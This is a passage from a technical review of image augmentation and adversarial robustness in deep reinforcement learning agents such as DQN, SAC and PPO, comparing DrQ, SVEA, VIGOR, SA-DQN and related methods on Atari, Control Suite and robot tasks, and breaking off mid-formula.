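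The 100 runs undermine the ranking of the published methods, but the five methods tested did not include Kostrikov and colleagues' DQN without augmentation, so nobody has checked the rise from 0.058 to 0.268 at this scale. A fourfold rise, with higher scores in 24 of 26 games, should still appear in such a check, though its exact size will probably change.

Agarwal and colleagues found the same problem on the DeepMind Control Suite. They compared methods including RAD and DrQ, and most of the methods' confidence intervals overlapped heavily. RAD's average of 717 against DrQ's 688 therefore doesn't show that RAD is better, but the gap between either score and 152 is large enough to be meaningful.

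### Games in which shifts hurt

Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021) found in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* that random shifts help in some Atari games and hurt in others. They trained the convolutional layers separately, without rewards, on recordings of skilled play. For each picture, the task was to pick out from a batch the one from slightly later in the same game. They then froze those layers and trained PPO agents on top of them.

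Agents did worse in Gravitar when the matching task used shifted pictures. Shifting each picture with a probability of 0.1, instead of every time, removed this harm and kept some of the benefit in other games.

This experiment applied the shifts to the matching task and used PPO for the reinforcement learning, so it does not test DrQ on a DQN. Its results are still consistent with the losses on Assault and Private Eye, and they suggest tuning the probability of a shift for each game. An agent trained with a probability of 0.1 would see unshifted pictures more than nine times out of ten. So few shifts may be enough for fast learning but too few to make the agent tolerate shifts, and only a test on shifted pictures could confirm this.

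### Tests on altered pictures

The DrQ, RAD and rQdia agents trained on shifted images, but all their reported returns on the DeepMind Control Suite and Atari come from tests on unaltered images. The results therefore concern robustness only in the first sense, that training reliably reaches a good return.

An appendix on DrQ titled "Robustness Investigation" tests robustness to training settings. Kostrikov and colleagues tried 48 combinations of batch size, learning rate and SAC's initial preference for varied actions on three tasks, and performance changed little. None of DrQ's experiments tested a trained agent on altered images.

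Laskin and colleagues came closer with PPO on Procgen, where they trained agents on a limited number of levels and tested them on new ones. The average scores over three runs, after training on 200 levels, were:

| Game | PPO | PPO with random crop | Best augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 4.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 (random crop) |
| StarPilot | 20.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 (blanked-out patches) |
| Jumper | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.9 (colour changes) |

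New levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so a better score on them doesn't necessarily mean that the agent handles visual changes better. In Jumper, where the agent has to navigate a new map, no augmentation beat plain PPO.

A second test, on a modified version of the platform game CoinRun, emphasised appearance more. The agents trained with half of the game's visual themes and played new levels with the other half. Augmentations that change colours improved the scores more than random crop did. This fits the idea that augmentation mainly protects against the kind of change it contains, as in Tow and colleagues' tests on Breakout.

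A direct test for DQN would take little compute. It would involve training one agent with shifts and one without, then testing both on the whole-picture displacements of 1 to 8 pixels that distinguish aliasing from location-specific weights. The agents should have similar scores on unaltered pictures, or the faster learner will look more robust simply because it plays better.

### Overfitting

Kostrikov and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced overfitting, which is when a network memorises its training examples instead of learning something that applies to new ones. They trained SAC with five sets of convolutional layers, ranging from 220,000 to 2.4 million weights and including those of the 2015 DQN. The larger networks generally did worse without shifts, a typical sign of overfitting, but all five did about equally well with shifts.

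In another experiment that supports this, Kostrikov and colleagues compared one large training update per step of play with four smaller ones that used the same total number of examples. The extra updates worsened performance on some tasks without augmentation but sped up learning with shifts, presumably because each update used the stored pictures in new positions.

But overfitting in Q-learning differs somewhat from overfitting in image classification, where the network memorises correct labels. A Q-network's targets come partly from its own estimates, which are nearly random at the start, so it can also memorise errors in those estimates.

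### Smoother gradients

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) argue that this second kind of memorising is the real problem. They recorded 15,000 steps of random movement on Cheetah Run, a task in which a simulated animal has to run. They then trained a Q-network on this fixed data, and used the Q-network to train a policy, so that exploration could not affect the result. The best recorded episode had a return of only 10.8.

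| Input to the Q-network | Final training error | Return of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted pictures | 0.021 | 86.5 |
| Unshifted pictures | 0.0021 | 9.2 |
| Unshifted, convolutional layers frozen at random weights | 0.023 | 43.6 |
| Unshifted, convolutional layers frozen after training with shifts | 0.012 | 77.6 |
| Unshifted, rewards added up over ten steps | 0.003 | 36.5 |
| Joint positions and speeds, no pictures | 0.012 | 79.1 |

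The network trained on unshifted images had a tenth of the error of the one trained on shifted images, but its policy was nearly useless. Its Q-values matched its own targets almost perfectly from the start of training but corresponded poorly to the actual returns. Convolutional layers with frozen random weights did better than trained ones, which suggests that the convolutional layers were the source of the problem.

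Cetin and colleagues trace it to the gradients that adjust the filters. Each cell of a feature map has a gradient that contributes to the filters' update. Without shifts, the gradients at neighbouring cells differed sharply, and the same jagged pattern persisted from batch to batch. This pushed the filters to respond to fine detail that helped the network fit random targets. A shift changes which patch of the original picture each cell covers, so each cell's gradient is applied to the filters through a slightly different patch every time. Over a batch, the jagged part of the gradients tends to cancel out, while the part that neighbouring cells share remains.

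Random shifts should smooth gradients less well in a DQN. The argument depends on neighbouring feature-map cells starting closer together in the image than the largest shift. They do in the networks used for continuous control, which have a total stride of 2, but in DQN's last feature map they start 8 pixels apart, twice the largest shift. However, Cetin and colleagues regard large filters and strides as a safeguard against the same problem, so a DQN may have less of it to begin with. DQN-type agents on Atari still gained from augmentation, which suggests that smoother gradients are not the whole explanation there.

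They also measured how sensitive the convolutional layers' output is to tiny changes in the picture, which bears more directly on robustness. The output was 2.85 times as sensitive in networks trained without shifts as in those trained with them. This hints that shifts might also protect against small perturbations, but the measurement covers internal features on one task, not the agent's actions or the worst change an attacker could find.

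### Switching the shifts off

Cetin and colleagues trained agents on Cheetah Run using DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ for continuous control. They applied random shifts for 500,000 steps and then switched them off. The agents did not get worse, and their returns rose slightly above those of agents that kept the shifts on. Agents that never had shifts failed to make consistent progress. This suggests that the gain does not come from learning to ignore the position of the picture, because agents should then need shifts for as long as they train.

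Switching the shifts off after 200,000 steps, or after 500,000 on a task with a four-legged walker, gave nearly the same final returns as leaving them on. In another test, a network learned to imitate a skilled Cheetah Run agent from 500,000 recorded steps without any shifts, and it matched the agent's performance. In this test, the correct action was available for every picture, so the network had no random targets to memorise.

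Cetin and colleagues conclude that shifts mainly stabilise early training. They also point out that the camera in these tasks is fixed relative to the simulated body, so invariance to shifts has no obvious use. The evidence is fairly strong that invariance is not the main reason shifts improve returns on unaltered images.

The researchers never tested the agents on shifted images, either before or after the switch, so the results don't rule out that shifts produce invariance. The agents may have learned to tolerate shifts without needing to, and they may have kept or lost that tolerance after the switch. Someone who wants a DQN to cope with shifted images should keep the shifts on until the end of training, even if the ordinary score would be slightly higher without them.

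A result from Stooke and colleagues doesn't fit the account based on early training and convolutional layers. They trained convolutional layers with shifts and then froze them, so bad gradients could no longer damage them, but SAC on the DeepMind Control Suite still needed augmentation to reach its best results. They conclude that shifts also restrain the later layers, which turn the features into actions. Frozen layers nearly closed the gap in Cetin and colleagues' own experiment, but that experiment covered only one task with a small, fixed dataset.

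Cetin and colleagues also built A-LIX, a replacement for random shifts that randomly mixes neighbouring cells of the feature maps and reduces the mixing as training becomes more stable. It smooths the gradients without altering the training images. On 12 tasks of medium difficulty, A-LIX averaged 720, compared with 671 for DrQ-v2. On Atari 100k, a version of Rainbow with A-LIX reached a median score of 0.411, compared with 0.268 for DrQ, although the underlying agents differ too much for a clean comparison.

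In a smaller test on four Atari games, mixing features generally worked better than shifting images. The exception was Crazy Climber, where the researchers suspect that tolerating shifts helps in the game itself. In the other games, an agent could apparently learn just as fast without seeing any shifted images, so fast learning is not evidence that it would keep playing well if the image moved.

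## Choosing and placing stronger augmentations

Training on small image shifts does not prepare an agent for new colours, backgrounds or distracting objects. Stronger augmentations can help with those changes, but they can also stop Q-learning from working, so the choice of augmentation and its place in the training update both matter. Most of the evidence comes from SAC, PPO and agents that learn a model of their environment, not from DQN.

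### How far the Q-values move

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, took DrQ agents that had finished training with random shifts and measured how much their Q-values changed when the picture changed. The agents used SAC on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Even new random shifts, which the agents had seen throughout training, moved the estimates a little. Some alterations they had never seen moved them much more:

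- Random convolution passes the picture through a small filter with freshly drawn random weights. This changes colours and textures but mostly keeps the outlines of objects.
- Random overlay blends an unrelated photograph into the picture.
- Affine jitter moves, turns or stretches the whole picture by a random amount.

A change in Q-values doesn't always change the action, but the agents' returns also fell. Laskin and colleagues' RAD, which trains SAC on random crops, scored 918 on Walker Walk after 500,000 steps. When Hansen and colleagues tested RAD on the same task with randomly changed colours, it scored 400, about 44% as much. This comparison is rough because the two scores come from different training runs.

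### Why strong augmentation destabilizes Q-learning

Hansen and colleagues found that applying random convolution or overlay where DrQ applies its shifts often slows learning badly. They attribute the slowdown to two causes.

One problem with stronger augmentations is noise in the targets. In an ordinary DQN, the target for a stored step stays the same until the next update of the target network. DrQ augments the next image as well as the current one, so the target also depends on the sampled augmentation. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the network estimates the value of the best next action as 2.00 from the original image. It might estimate 1.40 after one random convolution and 2.60 after another. The target for the same step is then 2.39 or 3.57 instead of 2.98, while the values of the two best actions may differ by only 0.02.

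In a DQN, the noise from augmentation also pushes the targets upward, because each target uses the highest Q-value among the next actions. Suppose two next actions are both worth 2.00, and augmentation independently raises or lowers each estimate by 0.50 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 2.50 three times out of four and 1.50 otherwise, which averages 2.25. Averaging targets over more augmented copies, as DrQ can do, would reduce the noise but not this upward bias.

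The other cause is what Hansen and colleagues call over-regularization. If the network trains only on heavily altered images and can't fit them well, the errors on those images dominate the updates. The Q-values then get worse for unaltered images too, and so do the target network's Q-values when it copies the weights.

### Keeping the targets clean

Their remedy, SVEA, changes only how the training update uses the altered pictures. For a DQN, it would work like this:

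1. Draw a batch of steps (s, a, r, s′) from the replay memory.
2. Compute the target y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) from the unaltered next picture, using the target network.
3. Make an altered copy of the current picture, f(s, ν).
4. Train the network on both copies of the current picture, with the same target for each:

L = α (Q(s, a) − y)² + β (Q(f(s, ν), a) − y)²

Hansen and colleagues set α and β to 0.5 in most experiments. If the target is 2.98 and the network estimates 2.90 for the original picture and 2.30 for the altered one, the loss is 0.5 × 0.08² + 0.5 × 0.68² = 0.23. Nearly all of the loss comes from the altered picture, so training mostly pulls the estimate for that picture towards the target, which the network computed from an unaltered picture.

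SVEA trains SAC's policy network only on unaugmented images. The policy network still benefits indirectly from augmentation because it shares convolutional layers with the Q-network. A DQN has no separate policy network, so this part of the method does not apply.

The "unaltered" pictures were still randomly shifted, because the researchers applied random shifts to everything by default. The closest equivalent for a DQN would be to shift both the current and the next picture, as in DrQ, and then apply the strong alteration only to one copy of the current picture.

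Across six alterations and five tasks, SVEA learned faster in 27 of the 30 combinations. DrQ could match SVEA's speed under random convolution by averaging over more altered copies, but this took about six times as much computing time. Hansen and colleagues got worse results when they removed either the clean targets or the mixed loss.

This may also help explain why Tow and colleagues' noise-trained DQN scored so much lower than the ordinary agent on clean Breakout screens. The noise-trained agent learned only from altered screens, in both its targets and its loss. Retraining it with clean screens in the targets and in half of the loss would be an easy way to find out how much of the lost score was avoidable.

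### Scores on new colours and moving backgrounds

Hansen and colleagues trained each agent in one fixed setting for 500,000 frames, then tested it with random colours or with videos playing in the background. The table gives returns averaged over five random seeds, and the maximum return is 1,000. All the agents use SAC.

| Test | Task | RAD | DrQ | SVEA, random convolution | SVEA, overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
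| Random colours | Walker Walk | 400 | 520 | 760 | 749 |
| | Walker Stand | 644 | 770 | 942 | 933 |
| | Cartpole Swingup | 590 | 586 | 837 | 832 |
| | Ball in Cup Catch | 541 | 365 | 961 | 959 |
| | Finger Spin | 667 | 776 | 977 | 972 |
| | Average | 568 | 603 | 895 | 889 |
| Video backgrounds | Walker Walk | 606 | 682 | 612 | 819 |
| | Walker Stand | 745 | 873 | 795 | 961 |
| | Cartpole Swingup | 373 | 485 | 606 | 782 |
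| | Ball in Cup Catch | 481 | 318 | 659 | 871 |
| | Finger Spin | 400 | 533 | 764 | 808 |
| | Average | 521 | 578 | 687 | 848 |

Random convolution and overlay work about equally well against new colours, but overlay is clearly better against video. With random convolution, SVEA scored below plain DrQ on the two walker tasks with video, although the runs varied enough that this could be chance. Overlay probably does better against video because an overlaid photograph adds shapes unrelated to the task, as a video does, while random convolution turns a plain background into another plain background.

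Hansen and colleagues' results for a simulated robot arm are more complete because they include success rates in both the training setting and 25 altered ones, with new camera positions, colours, lighting and backgrounds.

| Task | DrQ: training, altered | DrQ with random convolution: training, altered | SVEA with random convolution: training, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a mark | 100%, 60% | 59%, 77% | 100%, 89% |
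| Follow a moving mark | 100%, 69% | 60%, 89% | 100%, 96% |
| Push a cube | 76%, 26% | 13%, 12% | 72%, 48% |

On the first two tasks, the agents in the middle column, which trained only on altered images, did better in altered settings than in the original ones. Tow and colleagues' blur-trained DQN similarly failed on sharp images. Without the absolute numbers, the agents' retained scores of 131% and 148% make them look better than they were. SVEA kept nearly all of the original performance and also did best in the altered settings.

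*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of methods on seven kinds of visual change. SVEA averaged 726 over six control tasks, while DrQ-v2, which uses only shifts, averaged 626. On four robot tasks, SVEA averaged 83 and DrQ-v2 averaged 41. Stronger augmentation therefore kept its advantage in later tests by other researchers, though its margin on the control tasks was smaller than in the original comparison.

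### Which alterations are safe

As with shifts, a stronger alteration is safe for training only if the right action stays the same. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give mirroring as an example that fails this condition. If the ball in Breakout is to the left of the paddle, the agent should move left. Mirroring the image puts the ball on the right, but the action recorded in the replay memory is still "left", so training would credit the wrong move.

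Colour changes can fail in the same way. In Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts change colour when the player can eat them. If an augmentation makes the two kinds of ghost look alike, the image no longer shows whether touching a ghost will earn points or lose a life.

The augmentation also has to leave small objects visible. Blending in a photograph at 50% halves the contrast between a white ball and a black background, and the photograph adds its own edges and bright spots. After the screen is shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, the ball may be impossible to find. Looking at some augmented images at that size before training can catch this problem.

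DQN's greyscale frames limit the choice further, because random convolution can't recolour them and can only change their contrast, sharpness and which areas are light or dark. Tests of colour changes on SAC or PPO usually use colour images, so the gains may not carry over to a standard DQN.

Among the safe augmentations, the best is usually the one most like the change the agent is expected to face. SVEA's results with colours and video fit this rule. So do Tow and colleagues' cross-tests, in which DQN mostly became tolerant of the corruption it had trained on.

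### Choosing automatically

Raileanu and colleagues looked for a way to choose an augmentation during training instead of trying each one separately. They used PPO on the 16 Procgen games with eight augmentations, including crops, rotations, blanked-out patches and random convolution.

Their most successful method treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler picking among slot machines with unknown payouts. Before each training update t, the program picks the alteration f with the highest value of

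R(f) + c √(log t / N(f))

Here R(f) is the average return after recent updates that used f, N(f) is how often the program has picked it, and c controls how much the program experiments. Suppose c is 1, t is 100, and crops have an average return of 6.0 after 50 tries, while rotations have 5.5 after 5. Crops score 6.0 + 0.30 = 6.30, and rotations score 5.5 + 0.96 = 6.46, so the program picks rotations next. The average covers only recent updates because the agent keeps improving, which makes old returns misleading.

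On new levels, this method's average return over ten runs per game was 140, with ordinary PPO's set to 100. Choosing the augmentation at random gave only 103, so a poor choice can lose nearly all of the benefit. Always using crops gave 133, and the 7-point difference was smaller than the usual spread between runs. Two more complex methods, one that learned how to choose the augmentation and one that learned the augmentation itself, reached 105 and 101.

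The method has a weakness when robustness is the main goal, because it scores augmentations by the return on training levels, which don't include changes that appear only after training. Protection against webcam blur, for example, doesn't raise an augmentation's score if the training images are sharp. The same formula could instead use returns from a separate set of altered games, as long as the final test uses different alterations.

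Raileanu and colleagues also changed where PPO uses altered pictures. PPO uses the ratio between the probability of a recorded action under the current network and its probability when the agent took it. If the current network sees an altered picture, this ratio can change even though the weights haven't. They therefore kept the ordinary PPO objective on original pictures and added two losses that penalize differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered copies. With the best alteration for each game, this raised the score on new levels from 131 to 138. DQN doesn't use this ratio, but the method resembles SVEA in taking its main learning signal from clean pictures and training the outputs on altered pictures to match.

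### When moving the picture may be harmful

In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a platform game in which they could change one visual feature at a time without changing the rules. The player runs right and jumps over gaps and obstacles. For 34 pairs of settings, the researchers trained ten PPO agents on one setting and tested them on both.

For agents trained without augmentation, brightness changes, noise and other image filters cut the average success rate from 83% to 11%, but the distance covered fell by only 12%. The agents kept running but rarely finished, so measuring only distance would have missed most of the damage. Success rates can also mislead. An agent that always runs right and jumps succeeds 59% of the time but gets a very low return, because the game penalizes every jump.

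How well agents handled a new background depended heavily on the backgrounds they had trained on. Agents trained on plain black fell from 90% to 1% when tested on random noise. Agents trained on three background pictures did as well on a new picture (78%) as on the old ones (77%). Many Atari games have a plain black background, which may be one reason DQN agents can become so dependent on it.

The researchers then tried several augmentation methods on eight of the hardest pairs. Placing randomly coloured patches over the picture helped PPO on seven of them. These are six of the eight, with success rates in training and in the altered setting:

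| Change | PPO: training, altered | PPO with coloured patches: training, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven objects that look like the player | 75%, 6% | 100%, 34% |
| Four extra lights | 89%, 4% | 100%, 23% |
| Brighter picture | 90%, 4% | 100%, 16% |
| Light spreading from one point | 60%, 1% | 100%, 11% |
| Hue turned by 180 degrees | 86%, 1% | 100%, 3% |
| Red ground instead of cyan | 86%, 32% | 100%, 4% |

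The patches made training more reliable in every case, but performance in the altered settings stayed poor, and with red ground it got much worse. These figures also somewhat overstate performance, because they use each run's best result at any point in training.

CURL, DrQ, SVEA and PPO with random crops resized to full size all failed to learn the game, with training success rates of about 1%. Cherepanov and colleagues suspect that moving the image caused these failures. Crops sometimes cut the player out of the frame, and both crops and shifts change where objects appear on the screen. The agent may need those positions to judge distances and time its jumps.

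This is convincing for crops, because stretching a crop changes the apparent distance to the next gap, but less convincing for shifts, which move the player and the gap together. In the jumping game, placing the screen randomly had helped a double DQN learn this kind of timing, although the screen stayed in one place for a whole episode. CURL, DrQ and SVEA also differ from PPO in their learning algorithm, and the researchers connected them to the game through extra software. Running DrQ's underlying algorithm without shifts would show whether the shifts caused the failure. Until someone does that, it's safest to assume that a new game needs a short training run with shifts before anyone relies on them.

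### Shifts and overlays in robot models

Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, tested augmentation on much larger networks. They used PPO to further train two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on simulated tabletop tasks. These models take camera images and a written instruction, and output robot movements.

PPO trains an actor, which chooses the movements, and a critic, which estimates future reward and is not needed once training ends. Whenever the actor received altered pictures, training collapsed, and success on the altered tests ended between 0% and 4%. The researchers think the altered pictures led to so many bad actions that PPO's limit on large changes cut off too many updates. The collapse is also consistent with Raileanu and colleagues' point about mismatched probabilities, since the actor had collected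 its experience on clean pictures.

Giving the altered pictures only to the critic worked much better. The table shows average success under unfamiliar textures, lighting, object layouts, camera positions and sensor noise:

| Alteration for the critic | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Shifts of up to 10 pixels | 78.9% | 76.0% |
| Overlay | 81.7% | 66.0% |
| Shifts and overlay together | 75.9% | 69.0% |

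Ten pixels is about the same fraction of the width of these 224-pixel images as four pixels is of DQN's 84-pixel images. Adding overlay to shifts lowered the success rate for both models, though the rate stayed higher than without augmentation. Adding an augmentation can therefore hurt performance, even when each kind is useful or harmless alone.

The detailed results again favour matching the augmentation to the problem. For π0.5, overlay helped most with sensor noise, raising success from 40.7% to 67.8%. For GR00T N1.5, shifts helped most with new camera positions, raising success from 39.4% to 58.8%. Grooten and Vanschoren recommend finding the kind of change a model handles worst and choosing an augmentation that resembles it. They also tested overlay strengths from 10% to 90% on π0.5. Every strength beat no augmentation, and 50% did best.

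Each result comes from a single training run, because training such large models is expensive. The researchers evaluated one finished model twice and found differences of 0.06 points for π0.5 and 1.77 for GR00T N1.5, but repeating the evaluation doesn't measure variation between training runs. The ten-point gain from shifts is probably real, but differences of two or three points may not be.

The advice about actors and critics is hard to apply to DQN, where one network both estimates values and determines actions. It isn't universal even for actor-critic methods. Grooten and Vanschoren note that earlier research on small convolutional networks found it best to augment the images for both the actor and the critic. In their own experiments, they froze the image encoder, so the augmented images could affect the actor only through the critic's estimates. In a DQN, training on augmented images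 would change the image-processing layers directly.

### Disturbing the features instead of the picture

Another option is to alter the features that the convolutional layers produce instead of the images. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, first examined how new visuals change those features. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. In their own platform game, new backgrounds, lookalike objects and a changed player mostly moved the features along directions in which they already varied a lot during training. The ten directions with the most variation accounted for 85% to 96% of the average movement.

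They therefore added random noise along those directions during training. In each direction, the noise's standard deviation is the features' standard deviation multiplied by a strength setting. For example, a feature standard deviation of 2.0 and a strength of 0.9 give a noise standard deviation of 1.8. Equal noise in all directions made agents worse than no noise, so the benefit depends on how the noise is spread across directions. With PPO, the method raised the return in the altered versions of their game by up to 20%, and it beat ordinary PPO on all five Procgen games they tried. It also helped SAC on two robot tasks.

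With this method, nobody has to guess what the new images will look like. But the directions that vary most may carry information the agent needs, such as the position of the ball, and the researchers had to tune the method's strength for each game. The method also helped less when they inverted the colours, or changed the background, player and distractors together, because the features then moved in directions that had hardly varied during training. Inverting the colours also reduced Hsu and colleagues' DQN to random play in Pong, so this method may be weakest on a change that is known to break DQN.

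A more direct approach is to train the network to produce the same features for different versions of a picture. *Dream to Generalize* (Ha, Kim and Kim, 2025) does this with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next so that the agent can practise on its predictions. It uses a shifted copy and an overlaid copy of each picture, and trains the network to match the two copies and tell them apart from copies of other pictures. It also trains the model to match its predictions to the features of the actual overlaid pictures.

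Ha and colleagues' agent, Dr. G, scored 902 on Walker Walk with video backgrounds, while Dreamer, the earlier agent it was based on, scored 1. Park and colleagues later tested Dr. G on seven kinds of visual change, and it averaged 624 over six tasks, below SVEA's 726. A plausible reason for the weaker result is that Ha and colleagues' main test used videos, which closely resemble the pictures overlaid during training.

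Park and colleagues' own method, VIGOR, also uses a world model. Every image in a batch is shifted, and half also get an overlay. The model predicts the next features from both halves, and training pulls the predictions towards features from images that were only shifted. VIGOR averaged 778 on the control tasks, the best score in their comparison.

VIGOR's most useful results for other algorithms come from its tests of different mixtures. On two of the control tasks, shifts alone scored 690 on average, overlay on every picture 399, shifts and overlay on every picture 516, and the half-and-half mixture 823. On two robot tasks with harsher visual changes, shifts alone scored lowest, at 113, and the half-and-half mixture again scored highest, at 238. SVEA's half-clean loss follows the same pattern with a different algorithm, so it is a sensible starting point for a DQN. VIGOR still struggled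 when the camera turned, because neither shifts nor overlays imitate that change.

### Removing everything except the objects

One can delete the background instead of training an agent to ignore it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues did this on Atari with a method called OCCAM. It locates the objects on the screen and blacks out everything else before the picture reaches the network. Stricter versions replace each object with a plain white box, or give each type of object its own layer.

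The researchers trained PPO agents both on the masked screens and on the ordinary input of four grey frames, which they call "DQN-like" because of its picture format. They also tested ready-made DQN agents, without masks, on altered versions of 11 games, some with changed rules, and the scores fell considerably.

Masks made the PPO agents more tolerant of new colours, as expected, since a white box looks the same whatever the object's colour. They also helped in Pong with the lazy enemy, which stands still while the ball approaches the agent. The agent trained on ordinary pictures dropped from 21 to −4.4, while the masked agent that saw the objects in their original appearance still scored 20. An agent that received the objects' positions as a list of numbers fell to −21, so having the right information was not enough. Blüml and colleagues think that masked pictures, combined with convolutional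 layers, encourage the agent to use what is close to its paddle, namely the ball.

Deleting the background is risky when the background matters to the game. In River Raid, the player flies along a river and must avoid the banks, which the masks remove. On the normal river, the agent given ordinary images scored 7,849 and the agent given object masks scored 7,939. When the researchers straightened the river, the agent given ordinary images scored 6,689 (85% of its original score), while the masked agent scored only 2,904 (37%). The masked agent had apparently memorized the river's course.

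The masks also depend on detecting objects correctly. Blüml and colleagues used Atari-specific software, which locates objects consistently. On a noisy or blurred webcam image, a detector might miss a small ball, and the mask would then hide the ball from the agent.

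## Training against worst-case changes

Random augmentation trains the network on changes drawn by chance, while an attacker looks for the single change that does the most harm. If F is the set of allowed changes and y is the training target, random augmentation reduces an average:

average over f in F of (Q(f(s), a) − y)²

Protection against an attacker requires a low maximum:

maximum over f in F of (Q(f(s), a) − y)²

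For a small set, a low average also limits the maximum. DrQ draws from 81 shifts, so if the average squared error over all of them is 0.01, the largest can't exceed 81 × 0.01 = 0.81. But each of the 28,224 values in the stack can change to 255 other grey levels, which gives about 7.2 million single-value changes. With the same average of 0.01, the squared error on one of these could be as high as 72,000, so the average puts almost no useful limit on the worst case. An attacker who can move every value by up to one grey level has as many as 3^28,224 possible pictures, a number with more than 13,000 digits.

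The shifts also leave out the attacker's changes. None of the 81 adds one bright pixel to an otherwise unchanged game screen, so a network could have no error on any shift and still choose the wrong action when such a pixel appears.

Augmentation might still help indirectly by making the network less sensitive in general. Cetin and colleagues found that training without shifts made a network's features 2.85 times as sensitive to tiny changes. If the same factor applied to a DQN's actions, an attacker would need a change 2.85 times as large to fool a network trained with shifts. Huang and colleagues' perturbation of 0.001 would become 0.00285, which is still less than one grey level.

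### Augmented agents under attack

Nobody appears to have published a test of how agents trained with random shifts or crops perform under adversarial perturbations. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) notes that earlier work transformed images to improve generalization or speed up learning, and describes itself as the first in reinforcement learning to use transformations to defend against attacks.

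*Network Randomization* (2019) includes an earlier test of a strong augmentation in an appendix. PPO agents were trained with a random convolution in front of the network and a loss that matches the features of original and altered images. They were then attacked with FGSM, using an l-infinity limit of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels.

| Task | PPO: clean, attacked | Retained | PPO with random convolution: clean, attacked | Retained |
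|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, small version | 100, 61.5 | 62% | 100, 88.0 | 88% |
| CoinRun, large version | 96.2, 77.4 | 80% | 99.6, 84.4 | 85% |
| DeepMind Lab | 352.5, 163.5 | 46% | 368.0, 184.0 | 50% |

The improvement is clear only on the small version of CoinRun, which has a single fixed map. On the other two tasks, it is four or five percentage points. FGSM takes only one gradient step, so a stronger search for worst-case changes might eliminate even these smaller gains. The feature-matching loss may account for some of the improvement.

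For DQN, the closest test uses random noise as the augmentation. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained DQNs on Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist with Gaussian noise added to every picture, then attacked them with PGD. They report that training with noise made agents more robust, although returns on Bank Heist fell quickly as the attacks grew. Even the largest attack was small, with a total l2 size over a whole game of 89.25 grey levels, about a third of the change that turns one pixel from black to white.

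Results from agents that don't use images are no more encouraging. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (2026) tested two augmentations on a simulated running task, with an agent trained on recorded data. The augmentations improved robustness to PGD attacks by 1.4% and 2.4% when the attacker knew the agent's weights.

### Attacked pictures in the replay memory

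The obvious way to train against worst-case changes is to attack the agent during training and let it learn from the attacked images. Vahid Behzadan and Arslan Munir did this by adding the attacked images to DQN's replay memory. According to Zhang and colleagues, this raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to only −5, out of a possible 21. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that adversarial training can even prevent a deep Q-learning agent from learning the game.

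In Q-learning, unlike image classification, the agent's actions determine which screens it learns from next. If it acts on attacked screens early in training, it plays badly and collects little useful experience. Stored attacks also go out of date, because each was computed for the weights the network had at the time.

### SA-DQN

Zhang and colleagues therefore first formalized the problem as a state-adversarial decision process. For each true state s, the attacker may show the agent any observation in a set B(s). The agent chooses its action based on the false observation, but the game continues from the true state.

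They proved that some of these problems have no policy that is best in every state. In their example with three states, the attacker can show the agent the second state when it is in the first, and the first state when it is in the second or third. The policy that is best without an attacker then earns no reward, while an agent that acts at random earns some.

They also proved that the loss in value is at most

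α × (largest change in the action probabilities within B(s))

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward). With DQN's discount factor of 0.99 and rewards clipped to 1, α is 2 × 9,901 = 19,802. A DQN's action either stays the same or changes completely, so the bound is either 0 or 19,802. The discounted return can't leave the range from −100 to 100 anyway. For a DQN, the theorem is useful only when no allowed change alters any action, but it does indicate what to train for.

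SA-DQN trains for this by adding a penalty to the ordinary Q-learning loss. If a* is the network's preferred action on the original picture, the penalty is

max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

Suppose that on the worst nearby picture, a* has a Q-value of 0.97 and another action has 1.01. The penalty is the difference, 0.04. Training reduces the penalty until a* leads by at least c on every nearby picture, and a larger lead doesn't reduce it further.

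The margin can conflict with accurate Q-values. If the two best actions are really worth 1.00 and 0.98, a network whose estimates for them differ by more than 0.02 has at least one estimate wrong. The penalty also helps keep the action with the highest estimated Q-value ranked first, even if that action is a mistake.

Finding the worst picture in B(s) exactly would take too long. One approximation searches for it with PGD, which may miss it and make the penalty too small. The other calculates bounds on the network's outputs by passing the whole range of possible pixel values through the network, one layer at a time. These bounds always contain the true range of outputs but are usually wider, which makes the penalty too large.

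### CAR-DQN

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that an agent can become robust without performing worse on clean pictures. They assume that a small perturbation never changes which action is best. An agent that always took the truly best action for the picture it sees would then be unaffected by the attacker, so the policy that is best without an attacker is also the most robust.

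Their explanation for why ordinary DQNs fail so badly, despite aiming at the same policy, is that DQN reduces an average error. The average can be tiny even if every picture has a badly misjudged neighbour, because the misjudged pictures can take up very little of the space of all possible pictures. A small maximum error rules out such neighbours.

Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore trains on the largest error near each stored picture:

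max over s_ν in B(s) of |y − Q(s_ν, a)|, with y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

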